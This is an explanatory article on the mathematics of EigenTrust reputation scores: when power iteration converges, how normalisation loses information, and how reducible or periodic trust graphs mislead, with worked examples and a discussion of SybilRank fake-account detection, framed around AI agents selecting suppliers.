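# When EigenTrust-style reputation scores fail to converge, and what that means for AI agents choosing counterparties

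## How EigenTrust turns ratings into one score per agent

EigenTrust is an algorithm that turns the ratings members of a network give one another into a single global trust score for each member. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed it in 2003, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, to defend file-sharing networks against anonymous users who were spreading fake and corrupted files. A rating counts for more when it comes from a member whom others rate well. Every score therefore depends on all the others, so the algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly recomputes every score from the current ones until they stop changing. Whether the scores do stop changing, and whether the final scores help anyone decide whom to deal with, depends on who has rated whom.

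The old question matters again because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, now go shopping. An agent may need a data feed or a translation from a supplier it has never dealt with, and all it can consult is what others report. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 157 days of such purchases made through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service in the same exchange in which it requests the service. They counted 66 million payments between March and August 2026, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers, at a median price of one cent. Anyone can list a service there under any description, so the listing itself tells a buyer next to nothing. Third-party evaluators exist, but a minimum charge of around a dollar makes little sense for a one-cent purchase. (The researchers work at Circle, the company behind the digital dollars that settle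 most of these payments, so they have a commercial interest in the market.)

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, makes feedback about them public but computes no score from it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that any "score" an agent has under that standard reflects a choice made by whoever combines the records. EigenTrust is one way to combine them, and designers of agent systems are already using it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, uses EigenTrust scores to help set the weight of each agent's vote. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts EigenTrust to networks of general-purpose agents but warns that the original assumes fairly stable identities.

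### From dealings to a trust matrix

The raw material is a count. If agent i has dealt with agent j, its local trust in j is the number of satisfactory dealings minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

s_ij = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

Twelve good dealings and two bad ones give 10. These counts cannot go straight into a common pot, because a hostile agent could report a local trust of a billion in its accomplice and drown out everybody else. So Kamvar and colleagues normalise them:

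c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / sum_j max(s_ij, 0)

The numerator replaces any negative count with zero. The denominator is the rater's total, so each rater has exactly one unit of trust to distribute, however much it has traded. The c_ij values form the trust matrix C, with one row per rater. The trust graph shows the same information, with an arrow from i to j wherever c_ij is above zero.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have dealt with one another (agent C is unrelated to the matrix C). A has had twelve good and two bad dealings with B, and ten good ones with C. Good dealings minus bad ones come to 10 in both cases, so A splits its trust evenly. B has had three good dealings with A, but two good and five bad with C. B's count for C is therefore −3, which is raised to zero, so B gives all its trust to A. C has had four good dealings with each of the others, so it also splits its trust evenly.

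| Rater | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The trust graph has five arrows: A → B, A → C, B → A, C → A and C → B. Apart from self-ratings, only B → C is missing.

If an agent has no positive counts, the formula divides zero by zero. Kamvar and colleagues instead give that agent's unit of trust to pre-trusted peers, a few members whom the designers vouch for in advance.

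### Asking friends, then friends of friends

Suppose A wants an opinion that goes beyond its own experience. It can ask the agents it trusts what they think of agent k, and weight each answer by its trust in whoever gives it:

t_ik = sum_j c_ij c_jk

When A asks its friends about B, B contributes nothing and C contributes 1/2 × 1/2, so A's second-hand trust in B is 1/4. The same calculation gives 3/4 for A itself and zero for C, since B has no trust in C. A can then ask its friends' friends by multiplying by the matrix again, and so on outwards. If the trust graph is of the right kind, every agent that does this for long enough ends up with the same list of numbers. That list is the vector of global scores, t.

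Since the starting point then makes no difference, the algorithm can skip the individual questioners and begin from equal scores. Each round applies

t(k+1) = C^T t(k)

where C^T is the trust matrix with rows and columns swapped. In words, an agent's new score is the sum, over everyone who trusts it, of the rater's current score times the share of trust the rater gives it. Mathematicians call this power iteration. It stops when a round changes the scores by less than some small tolerance. A score vector that one more round would leave exactly as it was is a stationary vector. It is also an eigenvector of C^T, which is where the algorithm gets its name.

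For the three agents the rounds go like this:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 11/24 | 1/3 | 5/24 |
| 4 | 7/16 | 1/3 | 11/48 |
| Limit | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 |

In the first round, A receives all of B's 1/3 and half of agent C's 1/3, for a score of 1/2. A's score then alternates between being above and below 4/9, with the error halving each round, and after ten rounds it is off by about 0.0001. The limit is consistent with a stationary vector, because all of B's 3/9 plus half of C's 2/9 equals A's 4/9.

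A has the highest score only because B and C quarrelled, which left B with nobody but A to trust. If B had got on equally well with A and C, all three rows of the matrix would be even splits and all three scores would be 1/3. B may have been right about C, in which case C's lower score is useful. But A's score rose from 1/3 to 4/9 without any change in A's conduct.

The procedure assumes that trust is transitive: if i trusts j, then i should also give weight to j's opinions of others. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that a peer who supplies genuine files will probably rate others truthfully too. In *Flow-based reputation*, Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012) make the same assumption, but explicitly note that it merges functional trust, which concerns the transaction itself, with referral trust, which concerns an agent's word about third parties. They acknowledge that trust is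 not always transitive in real life, and they consider it meaningful to add up ratings only if all the ratings are about the same thing.

That assumption was reasonable in file sharing, where everyone exchanges the same sort of goods and would agree on which files are fake. It is less safe among specialised agents. A supplier of excellent weather data may be unable to judge a translation, yet EigenTrust weights its ratings of translators by the reputation it earned for weather data. *TrustFlow* (2026), a reputation scheme for marketplaces of agents, instead gives each agent a vector of scores, on the grounds that one number cannot represent expertise in several fields. Zhang and colleagues also keep reputation separate by topic. Both changes address competence, but neither stops an agent from giving a false rating when it would benefit from one, which is an incentive problem that needs separate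 treatment.

### The score as a share of time

The scores can also be understood as probabilities in a random walk, which makes many of the later difficulties easier to see. A walker moves from agent to agent along the trust arrows, choosing each arrow with probability c_ij. From A, the walker goes to B or C with equal probability. From B, it always returns to A. From C, it goes to A or B with equal probability. If the walker starts at a random agent, the score vector after k rounds gives the probability that it is at each agent after k steps.

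Over a long walk, an agent's score is the share of time the walker spends there. These shares can be worked out without a matrix. The walker reaches agent C only from A, and only after half of its visits to A, so C gets half as much time as A. The walker reaches B after half of its visits to A and half of its visits to C, so B gets three quarters as much time as A. The ratio is 4 to 3 to 2, the same as before. *Long-term behaviour of Markov chains*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the general theorem: wherever the walk begins, the share of time at a state settles at one divided by the average number of steps it takes to return there. The average return to A takes 9/4 steps, so A's share is 4/9. The theorem needs a graph in which the walker can get from anywhere to anywhere, but the iteration needs more than that, and in some graphs the share of time settles while the scores from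 round to round never do.

Kamvar and colleagues compare EigenTrust to the "random surfer" model of web search, in which a surfer follows links from page to page. In EigenTrust, a walker follows ratings from agent to agent without ever inspecting the goods, and an agent scores highly if the walker reaches it often.

### What the normalisation throws away

B's five bad dealings with agent C don't affect the matrix, because B's row would be the same if B had never bought anything from C. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a normalised value of zero can mean either a poor record or no record. Simone and colleagues give the example of David, who receives 900 negative ratings and no positive ones in one scenario, and 200 of each in another. His local trust is −900 in the first and 0 in the second, but normalisation makes both 0. Afanador, Oren and colleagues (2019) add, in *Extending Eigentrust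 with the Max-Plus Algebra*, that zero also covers pairs of agents that can never deal with each other because of the network's layout.

A buyer might reasonably place a small trial order with a stranger but not with someone who has cheated 900 times. If both have a score of zero, the buyer cannot tell which is which.

Normalisation also discards the scale of the ratings. In a further example from Simone and colleagues, Alice has given Bob and Charlie ten positive ratings each out of 1,000 transactions. If she had given them 900 each, the normalised trust would still be 0.5 for Bob and 0.5 for Charlie. From these values we can tell that Alice rates the two equally, but not whether she considers both excellent or both barely acceptable. *Trust transitivity in social networks* (2010) traces this to the requirement that every row sum to 1, which leaves only relative trust.

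Global scores have the same defect because they also sum to 1. In a network of 50,000 agents, the average score is 0.00002 however honest the agents are, and some agent always ranks first. Simone and colleagues note that a buyer who wants an honest seller gains little from finding the most trustworthy one in a pool of dishonest sellers. Relative scores can help an agent choose between suppliers, but not decide whether to buy at all.

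The calculation also discards how much experience a rater has. B's positive counts add up to three and A's to twenty, but each rater distributes one unit of trust, weighted only by that rater's own score.

Kamvar and colleagues accepted these losses for two reasons. Making each row sum to 1 protects against the billion-point rating. It also keeps the sum of the global scores at 1, so nobody has to rescale them after each round, which would take a lot of work in a network with no central computer. They judged the results good enough despite the losses, based on the number of fake files downloaded in simulations, where a wrong choice wasted a download.

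### Two ways to choose with a score

Kamvar and colleagues tested two rules for using the scores to choose a source when several peers offer a file. The deterministic rule picks the peer with the highest score. The probabilistic rule picks a peer at random with probability proportional to its score, except that 10% of the time it picks among peers whose score is zero. If the file turns out to be fake, the downloading peer removes that source from the list and chooses again.

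Say a buyer has offers from agents B and C and from a newcomer with a score of zero. The deterministic rule sends every order to B. The probabilistic rule gives the newcomer a 10% chance and divides the remaining 90% between B and C in the ratio 3 to 2, so B has a 54% chance and C has 36%.

The 10% gives new peers, who start with a score of zero, a chance to be chosen and earn ratings. Without it, they would stay at zero. Malicious peers may also have a score of zero and be chosen this way, so Kamvar and colleagues settled on 10% as a compromise, based on experience.

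Kamvar and colleagues compared the two rules by simulating twenty well-behaved peers and no malicious ones. Under the deterministic rule, the load concentrated on a single peer, which was on course to serve nearly every request it could answer. That peer was different in each run. Since all twenty were honest, its dominance came mostly from an early lead that grew as serving requests earned it good ratings, which brought it more requests. Under the probabilistic rule, the busiest peer handled 8% of requests, compared with an even share of 5%. The two rules kept out fake files equally well, and the researchers used the probabilistic one from then on.

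How accurate the scores need to be also depends on the choice of rule. The deterministic rule uses only the order of the scores, so changes that preserve the order don't affect its choice. In the three-agent example, the order A, B, C is already right after one round. The probabilistic rule uses the sizes of the scores, so even changes that preserve the order can shift business between agents. Choosing between only B and C, it would pick B 67% of the time after the first round, 57% after the second, and 60% once the scores converge.

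Kamvar and colleagues also let a peer blend the global scores with its own local trust, so that it can avoid another that has served it badly but treats the rest of the network well. With equal weights on the two, B's score for agent C falls from 2/9 to 1/9. But B also halves the score of every stranger, because normalised local trust is zero both for agents with a bad record and for agents with no record.

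### Words for the shape of a trust graph

Whether the iteration settles, and on what, depends mostly on the pattern of arrows. Three terms describe it.

A trust graph is irreducible if every agent can reach every other by following arrows, in however many steps. The three-agent graph qualifies. B has no arrow to agent C, but there is a way round:

B → A → C

A graph that fails the test is reducible. Equivalently, Afanador and colleagues call a matrix reducible if one can list the agents in an order that leaves a block of zeros in the lower left corner. The agents at the bottom of the list then place no trust in those at the top.

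A closed group is a set of agents who can all reach each other and whose arrows never leave the set. Suppose A stops trusting agent C and gives its whole unit to B. The picture becomes

C → A ⇄ B, with a second arrow from C to B

and A and B are now a closed group. Agent C still trusts them, but no arrow leads back, and a walker who steps from C to either of them will never return. In an irreducible graph the only closed group is the whole network.

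The period of a closed group has to do with the rhythm of return trips. List the lengths of all the routes that lead from an agent back to itself, and take the largest number that divides every one of them. In the pair

A ⇄ B

a walker who leaves A can be back after 2, 4 or 6 steps but never after an odd number, so the period is 2. Three agents who trust each other in a ring, A → B → C → A, have period 3. All members of a closed group have the same period, and a group with period 1 is aperiodic. *Class structure*, from the same course as the notes on long-term behaviour, has an example that combines the terms. A walker moves among four states, always from an odd-numbered one to an even-numbered one or the reverse, until it takes a one-way exit into a triangle and circles there for ever. The four states have period 2 but are not closed. The triangle is closed and has period 3.

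If one agent in an irreducible graph rated itself, the graph would be aperiodic, because a return trip of one step leaves 1 as the only common divisor. Sensible systems forbid self-rating. ERC-8004, for example, blocks an agent's registered owner from rating that agent. The period therefore depends on routes through other agents. In the original three-agent example, A → B → A takes two steps and A → C → B → A takes three. No whole number above 1 divides both, so the period is 1.

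## Existence, uniqueness, convergence and speed: what the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees

Asking whether EigenTrust converges raises four questions: whether a stationary vector exists, whether it is unique, whether it gives every agent a positive score, and whether the iteration converges to it. For a finite trust matrix that stays the same between rounds, each question has an exact answer that depends only on which arrows the trust graph has. The sizes of the c_ij affect the scores and how quickly they settle.

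### Four questions about one matrix

A stationary vector always exists. Rosenthal (1995), in *Convergence rates of Markov chains*, starts from a simple observation: multiply C by a column of ones and the same column comes back, because every row of C sums to 1. So 1 is an eigenvalue of C. It is also an eigenvalue of C^T, so there is some vector v that a round of the iteration leaves unchanged. This v might have negative entries, which make no sense as scores, but taking absolute values fixes that. For each agent j,

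|v_j| = |sum_i c_ij v_i| ≤ sum_i c_ij |v_i|

Summing the inequalities over all agents gives the same total on both sides, because each rater's trust weights sum to one. Every inequality must therefore be an equality, so a round also leaves the absolute values unchanged. Dividing them by their total gives a proper score vector.

The stationary vector is unique if and only if the trust graph has exactly one closed group. No arrow leaves a closed group, so it can hold all the score indefinitely, and each closed group therefore has its own stationary vector. If there are two, any weighted average of their vectors is also stationary, and nothing in the ratings favours one weighting over another. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the theorem that a graph with one closed group has a single stationary vector, which is positive for the group's members and zero for everyone else.

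It follows that the unique vector is positive for everyone if and only if the graph is irreducible, since only then does the closed group take in the whole network. (Uniqueness matters here. A network that consists of two separate closed groups also has stationary vectors with no zeros, but they are mixtures in arbitrary proportions.)

Finally, the iteration converges from every start if and only if every closed group is aperiodic. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) proves this for a model in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of those they listen to. Their update multiplies by the matrix itself and EigenTrust's by its transpose, but the result applies to both because the powers of a matrix converge exactly when those of its transpose do. In an irreducible, aperiodic network, a person's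 influence on the eventual consensus equals their EigenTrust score.

The convergence condition allows any number of closed groups. If there are several and all are aperiodic, the iteration still converges, but the final scores depend on the starting vector. The words "from every start" are needed because even in a periodic network, the scores stay constant if the starting vector is stationary.

### The theorem and why it holds

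Oskar Perron proved the first version of the Perron-Frobenius theorem in 1907, for matrices whose entries are all positive, and Georg Frobenius extended it in 1912 to matrices that contain zeros. For an irreducible trust matrix it comes to this:

- The number 1 is an eigenvalue and not a repeated one, and no other eigenvalue exceeds it in absolute value.
- Up to scale, C^T has exactly one eigenvector for it. All the entries of that eigenvector are positive, and every other eigenvector of C^T has some negative or complex entry.
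- If the period is h, exactly h eigenvalues have absolute value 1, and they are the h-th roots of 1. With period 2, for instance, they are 1 and −1.

(For irreducible non-negative matrices in general, some positive number r takes the place of 1.)

The theorem guarantees more for a primitive matrix, meaning a non-negative matrix that has a power with only positive entries. A trust matrix C is primitive exactly when its graph is irreducible and aperiodic. Every eigenvalue of C other than 1 then has absolute value less than 1, and the powers of C approach a matrix in which every row is the stationary vector. The scores therefore converge to the same distribution however they are distributed at the start.

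Most of these claims have short proofs. Multiplying C by a vector replaces each entry with a weighted average of the entries. An average can't exceed the largest entry in absolute value, so no eigenvalue can be above 1 in absolute value. Now suppose a round leaves a non-negative vector unchanged. If i has a positive score and trusts j, then j receives part of that score, so j's score is positive too. In an irreducible graph, a path of arrows leads from i to everyone else, so the vector is either positive everywhere or zero everywhere.

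To show that the stationary vector is unique, suppose there were two, t and u. Subtract from t the largest multiple of u that leaves no negative entries. A round also leaves this difference unchanged, and at least one of its entries is zero, because otherwise we could have subtracted a larger multiple. The difference must therefore be zero everywhere. So t is a multiple of u, and since both sum to 1, they are the same vector.

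Convergence depends on aperiodicity. In the three-agent example, a walker who leaves A can return in two steps or in three, and twos and threes add up to every whole number from 2 upwards. In any aperiodic closed group, return trips of every sufficiently large number of steps are possible, so after some fixed number of steps the walker could be at any agent, wherever it started. For A, B and C that number is four. Wherever a unit of score starts, after four rounds at least 1/4 of it is with A, at least 5/16 with B and at least 1/8 with C. These minimum shares add up to 11/16, so at least 11/16 of the unit is distributed in the same way regardless of where it started. The difference between any two starting vectors therefore shrinks by at least 11/16 of its size every four rounds. Since the stationary vector stays the same from round to round, every other starting vector converges to it.

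In a periodic group, a walker's possible locations after a given number of steps never include all the agents. With period 2, a walker who starts at A can be at some of the agents only after an even number of steps and at the others only after an odd number.

### What the iteration does in each case

Putting the conditions together gives five cases.

| Closed groups | Period | Stationary vectors | What the iteration does |
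|---|---|---|---|
| One, containing everyone | 1 | One, positive for all | Settles on the same scores from every start |
| One, with some agents outside it | 1 | One, zero for the outsiders | Settles on the same scores from every start |
| One | 2 or more | One | Oscillates from almost every start, though the average over many rounds settles on the stationary vector |
| Several | 1 in each | Infinitely many | Settles, on scores that depend on the start |
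| Several | 2 or more in at least one | Infinitely many | Oscillates from almost every start, and the long-run average depends on the start |

EigenTrust does everything its users might hope for only in the first case. The second case is easy to miss because a program that checks for convergence will report success even though a large part of the network has a score of zero.

It is a common slip to read the theorem for irreducible matrices as a promise about the iteration. Afanador and colleagues make it in a proposition that they say follows trivially: if the trust matrix is irreducible, EigenTrust yields the eigenvector that belongs to the Perron-Frobenius eigenvalue. What does follow is that the eigenvector exists and is unique. For a counterexample, let the quarrel between B and C become mutual, so that agent C also gives all its trust to A. Everyone can still reach everyone else, and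 the unique stationary vector is 1/2 for A and 1/4 for each of the others. But from equal scores of 1/3, A's score goes to 2/3, back to 1/3, up to 2/3 again and so on for ever. A program that waits for the changes to become small will never stop. Golub and Jackson use this same matrix as an example of a network that fails to converge. (As worded, the proposition also picks out the right eigenvector of C, which is a column of ones for every trust matrix. The scores are an eigenvector of C^T.)

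The same paper contains the reverse mistake. One of its examples has two closed groups, one of them a single agent who trusts only itself, and Afanador and colleagues conclude that the iteration doesn't converge there. In fact it converges from every start, because both groups are aperiodic, but different starts can lead to different scores. Their broader complaint, that EigenTrust gives a buyer little information on many reducible graphs, still holds after both corrections. But the two problems need different remedies, since averaging successive rounds would stop the oscillation in the quarrel example but wouldn't make the scores unique in a network with two closed groups.

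### How fast the scores settle

When the iteration converges to a unique limit, its speed depends mainly on the second eigenvalue, meaning the second largest in absolute value. The starting vector equals the stationary vector plus some error, which can be split into pieces that each belong to one eigenvalue. Every round multiplies each piece by its eigenvalue. Pieces with smaller eigenvalues shrink faster, so after k rounds the remaining error is roughly proportional to the second eigenvalue to the power k. Shrinking the error a millionfold takes about 20 rounds if the second eigenvalue is 0.5, about 130 if it is 0.9, and nearly 1,400 if it is 0.99.

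In the three-agent example the eigenvalues are the roots of

λ³ − (3/4)λ − 1/4 = (λ − 1)(λ + 1/2)²

so the second eigenvalue is −1/2. The minus sign is why A's score kept jumping from one side of 4/9 to the other. The root is also repeated, and C^T has only one eigenvector for it, which slows things down a little. Rosenthal gives a bound that covers such cases, and here it makes the error fall like k × 0.5^k instead of 0.5^k. The table of rounds for this example showed no such delay, since the error halved exactly each time, but that was luck: the start with equal scores happens to contain none of the slower part. If B holds all the score at the start, A's error after k rounds is

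(4 + 6k)/9 × 0.5^k

After ten rounds A is off by 0.007, whereas from the equal start it was within about 0.0001. The lopsided start takes about seventeen rounds to get that close. The extra factor of k never prevents convergence, because repeated halving eventually outpaces the growth of any fixed power of k. But anyone who extrapolates from a few well-behaved rounds may stop too soon.

Rosenthal proves that the second eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value if and only if there is one closed group and that group is aperiodic. A second closed group makes it exactly 1, and a period of 2 makes it −1. A value close to 1 or −1 therefore indicates a network that only just meets the conditions. Suppose the agents form two clusters, and every agent gives 99% of its trust inside its own cluster and 1% to the other. Even if the graph is irreducible and aperiodic, each round removes only 2% of any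 imbalance between the clusters' total scores, which therefore takes about 34 rounds to halve.

The usual stopping rule works badly on such a network. If each round removes 2% of the error, the scores change by only about a fiftieth of the remaining error. Stopping when the change falls below 0.0001 could then leave the scores about 0.005 from their limit. In a market with thousands of agents, where the average score is well below 0.001, that error is enough to make the ranking of the two clusters' members meaningless.

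Long distances within a graph can slow convergence, as clusters do. Rosenthal imagines a frog on a circle of 1,000 lily pads, which each minute jumps one pad to the left, jumps one to the right or stays put, with equal probability. The graph is irreducible and aperiodic, and in the limit every pad is equally likely. But because the frog moves at most one pad a minute, getting approximately to that limit takes more than 120,000 minutes, or nearly three months. The second eigenvalue is roughly 0.999987. Golub and Jackson describe the general pattern for social networks, in which cohesive societies settle quickly and those that are insular, or whose parts connect only through narrow bridges, settle slowly. Restarting from pre-trusted agents caps the second eigenvalue, which is one reason the method appeals to designers.

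Fast convergence doesn't mean that the scores are good, as a set of examples from Golub and Jackson shows. They suppose that everyone starts with an independent, noisy estimate of some true value, and call a society wise if its consensus approaches the truth as the society grows. If everybody listens equally to everybody, consensus is immediate and wise. If everybody listens to one person, consensus is just as immediate, but everyone inherits that person's error. Now suppose people put nearly all their weight on their own current opinion and only a little on others'. This can make convergence in either society as slow as one likes without changing whether it is wise. Speed depends on how well the network mixes, while wisdom, in this model, depends on whether any one person has too much influence.

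### A limit that only counts partners

There is a large class of networks in which the limit has a very simple formula. Suppose that trust is always mutual, so that i trusts j whenever j trusts i, and that every agent splits its trust evenly among its partners. If the network is connected, the stationary score of an agent with d_i partners is

t_i = d_i / sum_j d_j

We can check this by giving every agent a score equal to its number of partners. Each agent divides its score equally among its partners, so each partner gets one unit. Every agent therefore receives one unit per partner, and the scores don't change. In such a network, EigenTrust just counts partners. Conduct affects the score only by determining whether a partnership exists.

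Unequal weights don't necessarily help. If the two sides of each relationship report the same count about each other, so that s_ij = s_ji, the same argument shows that an agent's score is proportional to its total count of good dealings minus bad ones. For honest traders who rate each other well after every sale, that total is their volume of trade. The score can still be of some use, because an agent that has kept up many relationships has not driven everyone away. But a buyer could get the same information by adding up one column of the raw records, without any iteration.

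Real ratings are seldom so symmetrical, but a bias towards popularity can remain even when they aren't. *Absolute Trust* (Awasthi and Singh, 2016) gives an example with five peers. One had served two others, and each rated it 0.6. Another had served four, and none of them rated it above 0.4. EigenTrust's way of combining the ratings ranks the peer with four mediocre ratings first and the peer with two better ones last. This happens because EigenTrust normalises each rater's ratings to sum to one. One rater had dealt with only two peers and rated both low, but it still had a full unit of trust to distribute, and two thirds of that went to the top-ranked peer for a rating of 0.4. Awasthi and Singh built the example to support their own rival algorithm, but the arithmetic is right.

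### Stopping before the scores settle

If the limit only counts partners, any further information has to be in the rounds before it. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, a method built on this idea for finding fake accounts on social networks. Friendship on these networks is mutual, so a converged score would measure only how many friends an account has, not whether a real person is behind it.

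SybilRank begins by dividing all the trust among a few accounts that human inspectors have confirmed as genuine. In each round, every account splits its trust evenly among its friends. The method assumes that fake accounts have few friendships with real users, however many they have with each other. Trust can reach the fakes only through those few friendships, so it spreads to them slowly but among real users quickly. Cao and colleagues therefore stop after a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of accounts, which means roughly twenty rounds for a network of ten million. They then divide each account's trust by its number of friends, to remove the bias towards popular accounts, and send the lowest-ranked accounts to human inspectors.

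The SybilRank paper illustrates this with nine accounts, four of them fake. After four rounds, the fakes hold about 15% of the trust, and each has less trust per friend than any real account. At convergence, which takes more than 50 rounds, the fakes hold nearly half the trust and every account has the same amount per friend. SybilRank deliberately uses the dependence on the starting point that EigenTrust's designers wanted to eliminate, because the starting point contains the information about which accounts are genuine, and convergence erases it.

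Cao and colleagues also prove that if an attacker makes g friendships with real users at random, and trust spreads quickly among the real users, the number of fakes that rank above real accounts is at most on the order of g log n. Creating more fakes doesn't help the attacker, but befriending more real users does.

Cao and colleagues argue that early stopping would not improve EigenTrust itself, because its walker keeps jumping back to the pre-trusted agents. With those jumps the scores converge in about ten rounds on a network of 1,000, so there is no slow spread of trust to the fakes for early stopping to cut off. In simulations with 5,000 fakes attached to samples of real and artificial networks, EigenTrust's rates of false positives and false negatives were at least 20% higher than SybilRank's in most of the attacks. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping, because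 Cao and colleagues also divided each account's SybilRank score by its number of friends but used raw EigenTrust scores. They credit both differences for the result.

The larger test used an August 2011 snapshot of Tuenti, then the biggest social network in Spain, with 11 million users. Inspectors checked 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking and found that all were fake. From random samples further up, the team estimated that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts Tuenti was inspecting because users had reported them. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%, which the team attributed to fakes that had befriended many real users. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so the number SybilRank missed is unknown. The researchers also tried to confirm that fakes are poorly connected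 to everyone else by comparing random walks from fake accounts with walks from ordinary ones. The walks from fakes took much longer to settle, but this result was almost inevitable because the test used only fakes that SybilRank had caught.

Later researchers challenged the assumption that fakes have few real friends. In *SybilFence*, Cao and Yang (2013), two of SybilRank's designers, acknowledge that fakes can get past such defences by soliciting friendships, and they add users' negative feedback to the calculation. Boshmaf (2016) reports on Íntegro, which first predicts which real users are likely to befriend a fake. In tests at Tuenti, its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been around 10% or lower where the gap was widest, compared with 90% in the original study. *Friend or Faux*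 (2020) relies less on counting links. Its algorithm, SybilEdge, uses Facebook data on whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. Given one real and one fake newcomer who have each sent only a few requests, it ranks them correctly more than 90% of the time.

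## Trust graphs that split or drain into one group

Even when the scores settle, a reducible trust graph can cause problems if it has several closed groups, or one closed group and some agents outside it. Afanador and colleagues give a three-agent example of each case, small enough to work through by hand.

### Two groups with no trust between them

Call the agents in their first example X, Y and Z.

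| Rater | Trust in X | Trust in Y | Trust in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

X and Z form one closed group and Y forms another. (The diagonal entries are self-ratings, which a real system would forbid, but each letter could equally stand for a cluster of agents who mostly trust one another.)

The scores always converge here. The eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 0.5, and each round halves the part of the starting vector that belongs to 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Afanador and colleagues relied on the textbook condition for power iteration, which requires one eigenvalue to be larger than all the others, and so mistakenly concluded that the iteration doesn't converge.

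From equal scores they don't even move, because every agent receives as much as it gives out, and the result is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If X starts with the whole score, the rounds go

(1, 0, 0) → (0.75, 0, 0.25) → (0.625, 0, 0.375) → … → (1/2, 0, 1/2)

and if Y starts with it, Y keeps it. The same ratings can therefore give Y a final score of 1/3, 0 or 1. Y simply ends with whatever it had at the beginning.

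There is a general formula for the limit. For an agent j in a closed group G,

t_j = (sum_i t_i(0) u_i(G)) × π_j

Here t_i(0) is agent i's starting score, u_i(G) is the probability that a walker who starts at i ends up in G, and π_j is j's score when the iteration runs on G alone. The bracket is the total score that G absorbs, and π_j is j's share of it. *Limiting Behavior of DTMCs*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the theorem for a single walker, and averaging over the walker's starting point gives this formula. (If G is periodic, the formula gives the long-run average of the scores.)

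The absorption probability is 1 for members of G and 0 for members of any other closed group. For everyone else it satisfies

u_i(G) = sum_{j in G} c_ij + sum_{j in no closed group} c_ij u_j(G)

because the walker either enters G on the next step or moves to another uncommitted agent and continues from there.

One example in the slides has six states, which can stand for agents. Agents 1 and 6 trust only themselves, and the other four pass trust among themselves until it reaches one end or the other. Agent 2 gives a quarter of its trust to agent 1, half to itself and a quarter to agent 4, from whom a walker is equally likely to finish at either end. So agent 2's probability u of finishing at agent 1 satisfies

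u = 1/4 + u/2 + (1/4)(1/2)

which gives u = 3/4. If agent 2 starts with all the score, agent 1 therefore finishes with 3/4 and agent 6 with 1/4. Equal starting scores leave them with 1/2 each. The four agents in the middle always finish with zero, and their ratings affect only how agents 1 and 6 divide the total.

Suppose a market has two closed groups, 300 honest suppliers and 300 swindlers who rate each other well. If everyone starts with the same score, each group keeps its half of the total, so swindlers and honest suppliers have the same average score. The scores can rank members within a group, but comparisons between groups reflect only the starting scores.

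Always starting from the same scores hides this problem but does not solve it. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of network measures, defines EigenTrust scores as the limit from equal scores, which gives Y 1/3 in the example above. Some methods of ranking web pages by their links have had the same problem. Farahat, LoFaro and colleagues (2006), in *Authority rankings from HITS, PageRank, and SALSA*, proved that PageRank's scores are unique but that HITS and SALSA can return different rankings from different starts. They showed that whether this happens depends on how well connected a related graph is.

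Afanador and colleagues consider running EigenTrust separately on each group. They object that this requires knowing the structure of the network, and that it is unclear how to merge the groups' scores when the network changes. The first objection is weak when one party holds all the ratings, since a standard graph search finds the closed groups in time proportional to the number of arrows. The second is harder to answer, because if nobody has dealt with both X and Y, any conversion between their scores has to rely on information outside the ratings.

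### One group that takes everything

In their other example, which uses agents P, Q and R, trust flows in one direction.

| Rater | Trust in P | Trust in Q | Trust in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Q | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R is the only closed group, and the scores converge to (0, 0, 1) whatever the starting scores. If the starting scores are equal, Q's score first rises to 0.45, because Q gains more from P than it loses. After that, Q loses about a fifth of its score per round and falls below 0.001 after 29 rounds.

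Afanador and colleagues object that a buyer learns only that P and Q are not R. If R doesn't offer what the buyer needs, the remaining candidates are tied with a score of zero.

R's perfect score is also suspicious. Excluding self-ratings, Q and R each receive 0.55 in trust. Q gets all of it from P, while R gets 0.35 from P and 0.2 from Q. P is the only agent that has rated both of the others, and it prefers Q. R ends up with all the trust because it trusts nobody else, while Q gives R a fifth of its trust and gets none back. If R had given P even a little trust, all three scores would have been positive.

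### What a one per cent bridge does

In the example with two closed groups, suppose Y gives 1% of its trust to X and keeps 99%. One good dealing with X out of a hundred on record is enough to produce this split. Y is then no longer a closed group, so its score falls from 1/3 to 0, and X and Z get 1/2 each. Any smaller share above zero, even a millionth, would lead to the same scores, only more slowly.

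Even at 1% the change takes a long time. From equal scores, Y's score after k rounds is

(1/3) × 0.99^k

which takes about 580 rounds to drop below 0.001. In the first round Y falls from 0.3333 to 0.3300 and X rises by the same amount. A program that stops when the scores change by less than 0.01 would therefore halt at once and report about 1/3 for Y. A more patient program would report nearly zero from the same ratings.

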